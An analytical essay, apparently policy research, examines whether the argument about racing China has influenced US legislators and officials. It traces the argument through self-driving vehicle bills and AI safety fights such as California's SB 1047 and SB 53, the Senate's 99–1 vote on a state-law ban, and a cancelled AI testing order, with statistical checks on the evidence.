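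Each email told a story, offered expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, only gave background on the think tank. Each email also emphasized either technological competition or ethics. The competition story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China. The ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

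The researchers then recorded who clicked the links and who registered for or attended the webinar. The abstract of their journal article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, reports that expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, compared with the control emails. (Their later summary gives 30% for stories.) Legislators engaged equally with the competition and ethics frames, whatever their party.

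The 34% and 28% increases are relative. If 8% of offices had responded to the control emails, these increases would bring the share to about 10.7% and 10.2%. So most offices could have ignored even the most successful emails.

Equal engagement doesn't rule out a small advantage for one frame. About 3,650 offices received each frame. If roughly 10% of them responded, the margin of error for the difference between the frames would be

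1.96 × √(2 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 3,650) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points.

One frame could therefore have drawn about 14% more responses than the other without the researchers detecting it. But if politicians found the race with China uniquely gripping, the researchers should have seen it in a sample this large.

Clicks and webinar registrations measure attention, and legislators can pay attention to the same message for opposite reasons. One might click on the story about China because they want to protect companies from regulation, and another because they want rules that stop China from stealing American technology. In some offices, an assistant probably clicked instead of the legislator.

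No email claimed that a safety rule would make America lose its lead, so the experiment tested how legislators respond to the subject of competition, not to the argument against rules. The recipients were state legislators, who have no responsibility for foreign policy. Members of Congress might respond more strongly to mentions of China, or less strongly because they hear about it so often.

The researchers found that engagement varied more between legislatures than between frames. Offices engaged more in well-staffed, full-time legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy. A lobbyist with an argument about China might therefore find the most receptive audience in a well-staffed, full-time legislature with little experience of AI policy.

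### Measuring positions instead of clicks

In an experiment reported in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) randomly assigned state legislators to receive research on pending proposals and tested whether it changed their positions. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, he described working for a caucus in a southern legislature, where he met about 75 legislators and prepared briefings on 16 real bills.

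The same design would suit the China argument. A researcher could brief all the legislators on an AI testing bill, tell a random half that the bill would help China, and record who sponsors it or votes for it. The difficulty is the small number of legislators. With 75 people and one bill, the margin of error for the difference between the two halves would be as large as

1.96 × √(0.25/37 + 0.25/38) ≈ 0.23, or 23 percentage points.

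A study of a single legislature could detect only a very large effect. Zelizer reduces this problem by using 16 bills, so that each legislator provides several observations. A study of the China argument would need a similar number of technology bills, or several legislatures. Legislators also talk to one another, so those who weren't supposed to hear the argument could easily hear it anyway.

### Does Congress follow the public?

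If lawmakers take their concerns about AI from the public, an argument that sways voters would eventually sway lawmakers too. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for signs of this public influence on Twitter from 2017 to 2019. He collected 4.9 million public posts with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, then used keyword lists to identify frames. A post could contain more than one frame or none.

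The table shows each frame's share of posts. The last column shows the change in congressional posts about that frame in weeks when public posts about it increased by one standard deviation.

| Frame | Share of public posts | Share of Congress's posts | Change in Congress's posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 19% | 28% | +20.2% |
| Ethics | 5% | 28% | +13.1% |
| Competition | 4% | 13% | +3.7% |

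As a share of their posts on AI, members of Congress wrote about competition with other countries about three times as often as the public did. In early 2017, almost none of the members' AI posts were about competition or ethics. By the end of 2019, about a quarter were about competition and about half were about ethics.

Public attention predicted congressional attention to AI overall (+22.4%) and to innovation, but its effects on attention to ethics and competition were not statistically significant. Schiff suggests politicians may rely on military and foreign policy experts when they discuss competition. That is plausible, since the China argument seems to have spread among officials and companies before most voters had thought about it.

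The result for competition is weaker than it looks, however, because members of Congress posted about it only 0.81 times a week on average. The estimated effect was 0.03 extra posts per week, with a p-value of 0.73. These figures imply a standard error of about 0.09 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.14 to +0.20, which is between an 18% decrease and a 25% increase relative to the average. The public could therefore have influenced posts about competition as strongly as it influenced posts about innovation.

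Schiff also warns against treating the links as proof of cause and effect. A news event could lead both groups to post more in the same week, and people who use the hashtag #AI are not typical voters. A congressional post about China might also support a safety rule, oppose it or have nothing to do with one.

Only 13 of the 63 federal strategy documents in Schiff's earlier study mentioned public opinion as a factor of interest, which is another reason to doubt that it had much influence in those years. The large majorities for safety rules in recent polls may put more pressure on politicians now that many more voters care about AI.

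### How AI became a party issue

A message about the race could also divide lawmakers by party, as it seems to divide voters. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. They received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, about 2% of those they emailed.

When they had to choose between two views, 73% of the legislators said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern that innovators needed to take more seriously. The others said that AI's benefits for innovation were tremendous and the risks would be fairly easy to address. But only 45% said they would support a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, so many lawmakers who consider the risks serious are apparently not ready to support a specific requirement.

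The parties were close on the general question, with 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans choosing the risks. That six-point gap has a margin of error of about 16 points, so the survey could have missed a substantial difference. The parties clearly differed on how to regulate, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans choosing formal government regulation. Most Republicans preferred less formal oversight.

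Jacobson and colleagues also studied four state debates that ended in new AI laws. They identified four things that can make AI a partisan issue: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the bill belongs to.

| State law | What happened | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: software that assesses defendants before trial | Supporters dropped a requirement to prove the software free of bias and kept public access to its data | Unanimous |
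| Illinois, 2019 and 2021: AI in hiring | The first bill required notice and consent, and a later one required some employers to report applicants' race | Bipartisan, then some Republican opposition |
| Colorado, 2021: insurance pricing | Insurers opposed civil rights and consumer groups, and no academics testified | Party-line |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | Six academics supported limits, and only two witnesses opposed them | Some Republican support |

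The researchers do not mention China in their account of any of these debates. Lawmakers disagreed over racial bias and burdens on business, and companies sometimes wanted regulation. In Idaho, the trade group for bail insurers helped draft the bill because the software threatened their business. But the researchers chose only bills that passed, and an argument strong enough to defeat a bill would be easier to find among those that failed.

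At the state level, the rival is often another state. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi describes states competing for data centers and other AI investment, and large technology companies leading the discussion. In a study of 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, Parinandi and co-authors found that Democrats were more interested in consumer protection, while bills to promote economic development had no clear party pattern. A governor who fears losing a data center to a neighboring state has a reason to avoid strict rules even without thinking about China.

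The four triggers suggest which AI bills the parties would divide over when lawmakers use the China argument. Companies often make the argument, and Republicans in the survey ranked companies much higher than Democrats did as sources to listen to on AI. The argument also gives Republicans another reason to oppose formal regulation, which they already like less than Democrats do. A bill that requires government testing before release would therefore probably divide the parties more than one that only requires companies to tell people when they are using AI, because giving notice causes very little delay.

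## How has the argument fared in US bills on self-driving vehicles?

Since 2017, supporters of federal bills on self-driving cars have argued that the United States must lead the world in the technology. The House passed a bill that year, but the Senate never voted on its own version, and a successor had got no further than a House subcommittee by June 2026. The senators who held up the bill in 2018 worried about safety, state powers and the right to sue. Five of them set out their objections in a letter that didn't mention foreign competition.

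In AI debates, politicians usually use the competitiveness argument to oppose safety bills. With self-driving vehicles, they used it to support bills that loosened some safety rules and added others, so a vote for one of these bills wasn't simply a vote against safety requirements.

### What the bills would change

Federal car safety standards assume that a person is driving. A self-driving car with a steering wheel and pedals can meet them, but a manufacturer that wants to leave these out needs an exemption, and the law limits such exemptions to 2,500 vehicles a year. The bills would raise that limit and require companies to give the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) evidence that their cars are safe. They would also preempt state rules, so states could no longer decide how the cars must be designed or perform.

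| Law or bill | Exempt vehicles per year | Safety evidence | State performance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law in 2017 | 2,500 | Voluntary letter to NHTSA | Allowed where no federal standard exists |
| SELF DRIVE Act, 2017 (House) | 25,000, rising to 100,000 | Certification with test results and data | Banned unless identical to a federal standard |
| AV START Act, 2017 (Senate) | Up to 80,000 | Safety evaluation report | Banned on the subjects the report covers |
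| SELF DRIVE Act, 2026 (House) | 90,000 in a separate draft | Documented "safety case", plus crash and mileage data | Overridden by federal rules |

The House bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2017), set its limits for each manufacturer. Over the first four years, one company could have exempted

25,000 + 50,000 + 100,000 + 100,000 = 275,000 vehicles,

compared with 10,000 under the old limit. To get an exemption, it would have had to show that its vehicles were at least as safe overall as ordinary ones.

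The certification was a weaker requirement than it sounds. Companies would have had to send NHTSA test results, but the government could not have made them wait while it reviewed the documents. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Safely Ensuring Lives Future Deployment and Research in Vehicle Evolution Act* (2017), the process "cannot be used to delay the testing or deployment of self-driving cars". Like incident reporting for AI, certification would have required paperwork but caused hardly any delay.

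### Safety and leadership on the same side

House supporters of the bill rarely had to choose between safety and international competitiveness. At a June 2017 hearing, the arguments for the bill included wanting to "maintain leadership" while Europe, Australia, Japan and China tested their own vehicles (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2017). The argument was that leadership would avoid delaying safety advances and would bring jobs and investment. Bozzella (2017), an industry witness, emphasized safety in *Written Testimony of John Bozzella*, telling the committee that carmakers were making enormous investments to save lives.

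The committee approved the bill by 54 to 0. Its report emphasized traffic deaths, jobs and conflicting state laws. New York, for example, required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, while North Carolina required the controls to be stowed in self-driving mode, so no single car could comply with both. The report's explanation of why the country needed the bill mentioned testing abroad but didn't name China.

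In the floor debate that September, eight of the 21 speakers, four from each party, mentioned American leadership or competitiveness. Nearly all of them mentioned safety. Only Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, named China, warning that the United States might lose its position to "China or India or Western Europe". She called the bill "fundamentally an issue of American competitiveness". Nobody spoke against the bill, and the House passed it by voice vote (Congressional Research Service, 2017).

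Because everyone supported the bill, it is impossible to tell what the competitiveness argument added. Members had heard that human error was behind 94% of crashes, so they could support the bill for safety reasons alone. In the expectancy-value model, members evaluated the bill positively on both safety and competitiveness, so shifting weight from one to the other would hardly have changed anyone's attitude. The debate shows that politicians of both parties were comfortable with the competitiveness argument before the rivalry with China dominated technology policy.

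Some members of Congress worried about jobs. Earl Blumenauer, an Oregon Democrat, pointed out that driving was the most common job for men without a college education. The bill left out commercial vehicles such as trucks, but National Journal (2017) still expected labor groups and safety advocates to fight it.

### Why the Senate bill stalled

The Senate's AV START Act also began with unanimous support in committee, in October 2017. Based on the Eno Center for Transportation's *Section-by-Section Comparison of House and Senate Autonomous Vehicle Bills* (2017), the bill looks slightly stricter than the House version on one point, because companies would have had to submit their safety reports within 90 days of the law taking effect. The House bill would have given NHTSA two years to write the rule on certifications, and companies would have sent simpler letters until then.

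Opposition began before any fatal crash. Senator Dianne Feinstein of California said in December 2017 that she was "strongly opposed" and didn't want untested vehicles on freeways, according to Reason. On March 14, 2018, she and four other Democrats wrote to the bill's authors, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Tom Udall (2018). They agreed the technology could save many lives but objected that the bill would block state safety rules indefinitely, even if federal standards never arrived. They wanted self-driving cars to be no more likely to crash than other cars, and they wanted limits on exemptions to apply to each company rather than to each model.

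Four days later, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that video showed the driver wasn't paying attention, and that the car's software had detected Herzberg but hadn't identified her as a person. The next day, a coalition of consumer and safety groups asked senators to wait for the crash investigators (Consumer Federation of America, *Consumer and Safety Groups Urge Senators to Delay Consideration*, 2018). But John Thune, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee and co-wrote the bill, took the crash as a reason to act, saying Congress needed to update the rules and direct manufacturers to address safety.

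The crash probably hardened existing opposition to the bill, but it didn't obviously doom the bill. In July, Bigelow (2018), in *Safety Advocates Sound Alarm on Self-Driving-Vehicle Legislation*, still thought the opponents were unlikely to succeed because the bill had broad support. That summer, groups also fought a plan to attach it to an aviation bill. Brooks (2026) later made similar objections to a new House bill, but the most effective opponents in 2018 were lawyers.

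Trial lawyers, who represent people injured in crashes, feared that companies would use arbitration clauses, which make customers give up the right to sue and take any dispute to a private arbitrator. They wanted the bill to ban these clauses for self-driving cars. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *American Association for Justice Places Trial Lawyer Interests over Saving Lives* calls this demand a side issue that served the lawyers' own interests. The institute favors free markets and wanted the bill to pass, but it is right that the dispute had little to do with how safely the cars drove.

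In December 2018, Thune and the bill's Democratic co-author, Gary Peters, tried to win over the critics with a new draft. The table draws on the Eno Center for Transportation's *New AV START Discussion Draft Addresses Some Stakeholder Concerns* (2018) and the Los Angeles Times.

| Objection | Main critics | Response in the December draft |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law would block state safety rules indefinitely | Five Democratic senators | Confirmed that states could enforce traffic laws, but set no end date that satisfied Senator Markey |
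| Exempt cars might be less safe | Senators and consumer groups | Annual review of exemptions, which would expire after five years at most |
| Cars might not recognize people on the road | Cycling and pedestrian groups | Reports on how cars detect and respond to them |
| Hackers could attack the cars | Senators and 27 organizations | More cybersecurity studies |
| Arbitration clauses would stop victims from suing | Trial lawyers | Clauses invalid for deaths and injuries, with an exception tied to federal standards |

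The trial lawyers' association said on a Monday that it could support the arbitration section of the AV START Act, but by Friday it had read the rest and opposed the bill. Thune had called the group a "big part of the equation" for winning Democratic votes, according to Courtney's *Driverless Cars Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support*. Consumer groups also objected, complaining in Consumer Federation of America's *Letter to Senate on AV START Act* (2018) that the bill didn't even require self-driving cars to meet all current safety standards. The congressional session ended without a vote on the bill.

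### Did the argument fail?

A few senators could block the bill no matter what the other 90 or so thought. Eno explains that the majority leader would not give floor time to bills outside a short must-pass list unless all senators agreed in advance to limit debate. Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Car Safety Legislation Stalls in The Senate* reports that at least three Democrats (Feinstein, Richard Blumenthal and Edward Markey) placed holds, which signal that a senator will not give that agreement.

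That is a very demanding test for any argument. Suppose each of the 100 senators had only a 2% chance of objecting, and they decided independently. The chance that nobody would object is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

If each senator had a 98% chance of letting the bill through, at least one would block it about 87% of the time. Senators influence one another, so the real figure would be different, but a stalled bill is still poor evidence of what most senators believed.

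Supporters used the argument while the bill was stuck. According to Consumer Watchdog, they feared that a long delay would help other countries develop the vehicles. The argument didn't persuade the three senators to drop their holds. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether it kept other senators on the bill's side or made no difference.

The bill was also less urgent than the talk of a race implied. Courtney reported that Waymo and General Motors had launched or would soon launch commercial services without a federal law. Senators could reasonably conclude that blocking the bill wouldn't stop American companies, and it didn't stop Waymo. More than six years after the bill died, Loyola (2025), in *Paving the Way for Autonomous Vehicles*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that America was starting to fall behind but described it as arguably still the leader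 in the technology. Companies might still have moved faster with a law, particularly if they wanted to build cars without steering wheels.

### From leadership to a race with China

Politicians became much more specific about the rival after 2017.

| Date | Speaker or setting | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | House hearing | "maintain leadership", with China as one of several places testing the vehicles |
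| September 2017 | Debbie Dingell, Democrat | "China or India or Western Europe" |
| February 2020 | Cathy McMorris Rodgers, Republican | "Do we want China to win that race" |
| April 2025 | Sean Duffy, Secretary of Transportation | "an innovation race with China" |

The Truth About Cars' *Something to Agree On* (2020) reports that McMorris Rodgers also accused China of testing on American roads, collecting information on Americans and stealing their technology. A House Energy and Commerce Committee transcript (2020) shows that members at the same hearing heard that more than 4.4 million Americans worked as drivers of some kind. Concern about those jobs remained despite the stronger language about China, and Congress passed no law on the vehicles that year either.

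Duffy used the argument to introduce the Transportation Department's Automated Vehicle Framework. Loyola describes its measures as streamlining reporting requirements, making it easier to test prototypes and removing obstacles to selling the technology. Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* quotes its goal of "removing unnecessary regulatory barriers". The framework is the clearest case of an official citing China while easing a safety requirement. But the Trump administration favored deregulation in many other areas, so it might well have made the same changes with a different justification. Duffy also didn't need to persuade Congress, because the department could make these changes itself.

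### The bills of 2026

In January 2026, Bob Latta, the Ohio Republican behind the 2017 bill, presented a draft of a new SELF DRIVE Act that he wrote with Dingell. It would be the first federal statute dedicated to autonomous vehicle safety, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A summary by BillTrack50 (2026) lists American leadership among the bill's aims.

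In some ways the new bill is stricter than the old one. Manufacturers would have to prepare a "safety case", an argument, with evidence, that their vehicles are safe. They would also have to report crashes and mileage to a national database, according to PolicySoup's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). The mileage makes it possible to compare crash rates between fleets that drive different distances. The safety duties in the main House bill therefore grew even as the talk about China got tougher. But a separate draft from the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, would raise the limit on exempt vehicles to 90,000, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*.

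Even so, the subcommittee approved the new bill by only 12 to 11 in February, after approving the 2017 bill by voice vote. Dingell withdrew her sponsorship and voted no. She still expected Congress to agree on a bipartisan law eventually but insisted that safety was of "the utmost importance", Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported. Members were concerned about the loss of state powers and about data requirements that some saw as insufficient. Dingell had made the most explicit competitiveness argument in the 2017 debate, so her vote shows that a lawmaker can accept that argument and still reject a bill meant to make the US more competitive.

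Supporters didn't rely mainly on China in the subcommittee either. Latta presented the bill as filling gaps in safety law, according to Briceno's *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) quoted another Republican who stressed the lives saved by reducing human error, and also reported resistance from unions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) emphasized road safety and the patchwork of state laws. Perhaps supporters thought these arguments were more likely to win over Democrats worried about safety.

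Comparing the votes can't establish that tougher language about China reduced Democratic support for the bill, because the two bills differed and too much else had changed. By 2026 the cars were carrying passengers in several cities, people had seen what could go wrong, and the parties cooperated less than they had nine years before.

The bill had not got beyond the subcommittee by June, according to CongressDocket. Two related bills did better in May:

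- The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act passed the full committee by 48 to 1. Consumer Reports welcomed its safety measures, which include action against misleading claims about how much a car can do by itself.
- The BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transportation bill, passed another House committee by 62 to 2 with a federal framework for self-driving commercial vehicles such as trucks. Holland & Knight (2026) thought it uncertain whether the House would agree on broader rules or the Senate would take up the subject before the session ended.

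These large majorities were voting on money for roads and bridges as well as on self-driving vehicles, and few members would reject that money because of a section on trucks. The session ends in early January 2027, and any bill that Congress hasn't passed by then will have to start again.

Mishaps on the road have pushed the Trump administration back toward regulation. In July 2026 it was drafting requirements for how self-driving cars behave in traffic, according to *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo cars had just been involved in traffic jams in San Francisco on July 4, and they had also malfunctioned during a power outage (DiFeliciantonio, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, 2026). The officials who had warned of a race with China in 2025 evidently didn't think that race ruled out new safety rules.

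In November, a bill to allow self-driving cars in Washington, D.C., stalled in a council committee over concerns about jobs and public safety, according to *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026). Some supporters of the technology still blame trial lawyers for blocking it. In *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) calls the industry that profits from crashes the biggest obstacle to safer cars.

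### When rivalry justifies a restriction

The same rivalry has produced one of the strictest federal rules on car technology. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department banned certain Chinese and Russian technology from connected passenger cars, which exchange data with outside networks. Officials feared that a foreign government could collect data on Americans or take control of cars remotely.

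The ban on software for connectivity and automated driving starts with 2027 model-year cars, and the ban on connectivity hardware starts with the 2030 model year. Companies with close enough ties to China or Russia can't sell new connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there. The rule also burdens American carmakers, which have to trace where their software comes from and declare that they comply.

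McMorris Rodgers had raised the same fear about data in 2020, but as a reason to help American companies put self-driving cars on the road sooner. A lawmaker who accepts that China is a threat could therefore support fewer rules for American companies, more rules against Chinese technology, or both.

Some members of Congress want to go further than the Commerce Department. In July 2026, a Senate committee approved the Connected Vehicle Security Act, which its sponsor, Ohio Republican Bernie Moreno, said would prevent a "massive national security threat" (Roll Call, *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel*, 2026). Two senators, one from each party, pushed for a floor vote in September while Xi Jinping was visiting Washington (Roll Call, *Vote on Chinese car imports bill sought as Xi meets with Trump*, 2026). The House's Motor Vehicle Modernization Act would also ban imports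 from any manufacturer "controlled by a foreign adversary" (Ratchet+Wrench, *House Advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026 for Full Vote*).

These measures are easier to support than a safety test for American cars because they shut out foreign competitors as well as possible spies, so voters and lawmakers don't have to choose between security and the success of American companies. Still, mentioning China doesn't settle the details. *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* (Li, 2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee that approved Moreno's bill and has said that America must beat China in AI, wanted a narrower ban and warned that the bill would need substantial revisions to become law.

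## How has the argument fared in fights over AI rules?

The argument about China has had more success with President Trump than with Congress or state legislatures. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules that supporters had said would help beat China. California and New York passed safety laws despite similar warnings. But in May 2026 Trump called off an order on testing AI models because "we're leading China", and 12 days later he signed a version that cut the government's time for the tests by two-thirds.

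### California's first attempt

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. Opponents argued, among other things, that the bill would hurt competitiveness, though the rival they had in mind was often another state. OpenAI, for example, warned that engineers and companies might leave California.

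The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His main stated objection was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for something risky. Newsom had good reason to listen to warnings about companies leaving, since California depends on the AI industry, but the veto is weak evidence that those warnings were decisive.

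### From a hearing to a 99–1 vote

In 2025 the fight moved to Washington, where the question was whether states could regulate AI at all. Senator Ted Cruz helped set up the debate with a May hearing called "Winning the AI Race". He said beforehand that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and avoid European-style rules, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th*.

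In his opening statement, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Cruz named China as the rival but used Europe to show what regulation does. He said that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and that America's is now more than 50% larger, almost entirely because of technology and shale oil and gas. This is poor evidence about AI safety rules, because shale has nothing to do with software regulation and a comparison of two economies over 30 years can't isolate the effect of one policy.

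In the questioning recorded in *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), Cruz asked how harmful it would be to the race if the government had to approve AI systems in advance. Sam Altman of OpenAI said it would be "disastrous". Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, replied that nobody on the committee was proposing European-style approval, and asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it was not. Cruz and Altman had applied the China argument to a much stricter rule than any the senators were considering.

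Cruz also said that California's SB 1047 had been "overwhelmingly defeated", although the legislature had passed it.

Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, accepted the race framing and argued that common technical standards would help American companies move faster. Three of the four witnesses agreed that a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, needed to set them. Altman, the fourth, thought the agency's involvement unnecessary but possibly helpful. Cruz was suspicious of the idea because he considered "standards" a code word for regulations.

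Cruz then championed a 10-year ban on state AI regulation as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Lawmakers later changed the ban so that only states that held back from regulating AI could get certain federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release *ICYMI* claimed that the provision "helps the U.S. beat China in the AI race". It quoted 11 supporters, mostly business and conservative groups. Six mentioned American leadership or competitiveness, but only one named China. Five complained about a patchwork of state laws, and four others asked for national or more consistent rules. The cost of complying with different state laws may therefore have mattered to these groups as much as the race did.

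Opponents of the AI regulatory ban mostly raised issues other than competition with China. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes letters from Republican governors defending their states' powers and from parents whose children had died after online harms. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, said that Congress had failed to protect children and entertainers while states had acted. Axios (2025) also reported that some Republicans objected to putting popular internet grants at risk. Someone could accept all of these objections and still believe that America is racing China.

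The 99–1 result makes the opposition look more solid than it was a few hours earlier. Cruz and Blackburn had agreed on a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and on AI copies of musicians' voices. Blackburn backed out on the last night. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily", and even the head of the children's group Common Sense Media, who opposed the ban, thought it had looked like it might survive.

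The Senate had 47 Democrats and 53 Republicans. If every Democrat voted to remove the ban, four Republicans would be enough:

47 + 4 = 51

The Texas Tribune (2025) had reported that Josh Hawley wanted the ban removed and that Rand Paul would vote to remove it. Blackburn and Susan Collins then sponsored the amendment that removed it, according to Inside Privacy. Those four bring the known votes for removal to exactly 51. Without Blackburn there would have been 50, and a tie would have left the ban in the bill. Other Republicans may have been ready to join, so Blackburn may not have decided the outcome. But it is quite possible that worries about children and about country singers in Tennessee mattered more that night than anything said about China.

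Once the ban was sure to lose, its supporters had little reason to keep defending it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. The vote therefore doesn't show that 99 senators rejected the competitiveness argument. Many may have accepted it but disliked a ban that took power from their states without replacing state rules with federal ones. Cantwell also presented the result as good for the AI race. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, she said it would allow work on a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership".

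### Preemption by other routes

In November 2025, StateScoop reported that House Republican leaders wanted to put a similar ban in the annual defense bill. Within weeks the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the bill wasn't the "best place" for it, even though a defense bill would seem to suit an argument about a foreign rival. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes both defeats to the lack of a meaningful federal standard to replace the state laws. If that is right, lawmakers might accept preemption as part of a national safety law, but the China argument wasn't strong enough to persuade them to accept it without one.

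State officials had also disputed the argument's prediction that state rules drive the industry away. In a letter to congressional leaders, published by the California Attorney General (2025), they pointed out that California regulates technology and is still home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies. This is a fair answer to the general prediction, but it is weaker evidence about AI safety laws, because California's was only two months old and most of the companies had settled there long before.

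Trump then acted without Congress, signing an order to fight state AI laws on December 11. Built In's *Trump’s Bid to Wipe Out State AI Laws Could Impact Your Job* quotes a post in which he wrote that America was beating all other countries but "that won't last long" if companies needed 50 approvals. At the signing ceremony, he said that China was unified because only President Xi had a vote, according to NewsNation's *Trump signs order to fight state AI laws*. That is an argument for a single set of rules, which could just as well be strict.

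The White House order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says companies must be free from "cumbersome regulation" to win the race. It also objects that state laws conflict with one another, force "ideological bias" into AI models and reach beyond state borders. Someone could agree with any of these three objections without caring about competition with China.

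An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one uses lawsuits and money:

- The Justice Department had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to some of the remaining federal broadband money.
- Other agencies had to consider refusing grants to states unless they agreed not to enforce such laws.
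- Trump's advisers had to draft a law that would override conflicting state rules.

The advisers' draft could not override state laws on child safety, and the threat to those laws had been one of the main objections to Cruz's ban in July. In *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, Arroyo (2025) mentions the ban's failure and California's new safety law as background to the order.

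The next attempt in Congress was more modest. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a federal framework that would override some state laws for three years. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, the draft covered only laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group still objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The proposed bans on state laws had shrunk from 10 years to five to three, even as politicians talked more about the AI race.

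### California and New York go ahead

While federal politicians debated bans on state AI laws, California and New York passed the kind of law the bans would have blocked. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, makes the largest developers publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. It doesn't make them wait for approval, so Trump's complaint about 50 approvals doesn't apply to it. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, the same month Trump issued his order against state laws.

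Opponents didn't stop either law, but the final rules were much lighter than the first proposals. SB 53 omits SB 1047's requirements for outside audits and a shutdown switch. Hochul negotiated changes that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

The competitiveness argument may have helped to weaken the rules, but it is hard to tell because companies also had ordinary reasons to want lower fines and less paperwork, and Newsom's veto had already shown legislators roughly what a governor would sign. The argument is also harder to make against lighter rules. Publishing a safety plan takes a company hardly any time, which may be why Leading the Future, the super PAC that had said the RAISE Act would help China, could later support it.

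### The order Trump wouldn't sign

The clearest case of the argument changing a federal decision began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. The model was so good at finding software weaknesses, which hackers can exploit, that the company gave it only to a small group of trusted partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street banks. Officials then spent weeks negotiating an order under which AI companies could choose to give national security agencies their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release.

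The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign it on May 21. The White House canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air, according to Lawfare. Trump told reporters he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, called Trump that Thursday. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build advanced AI models, made similar calls. Earlier that week, Sacks had reportedly said he wouldn't oppose the order.

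The China argument was an odd one to use against the order because the order was voluntary. A company that thought 90 days of testing would make it lose the lead could have declined, and at least two of the leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, were in favor. Sacks therefore had to argue against what the order might become. He reportedly told Trump that the tests would in practice turn into a licensing system, and that a later president could easily make them compulsory.

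The cancellation may have had other causes. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were fighting over who would run the tests. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, had compared the plan to the approval of new drugs, and the White House chief of staff publicly rebuked him. Musk and Zuckerberg also had a business interest in releasing models quickly. Trump's explanation is the best evidence that China mattered, but politicians don't always give their main reason, and protecting a lead over China is easier to defend in public than acting on calls from friends.

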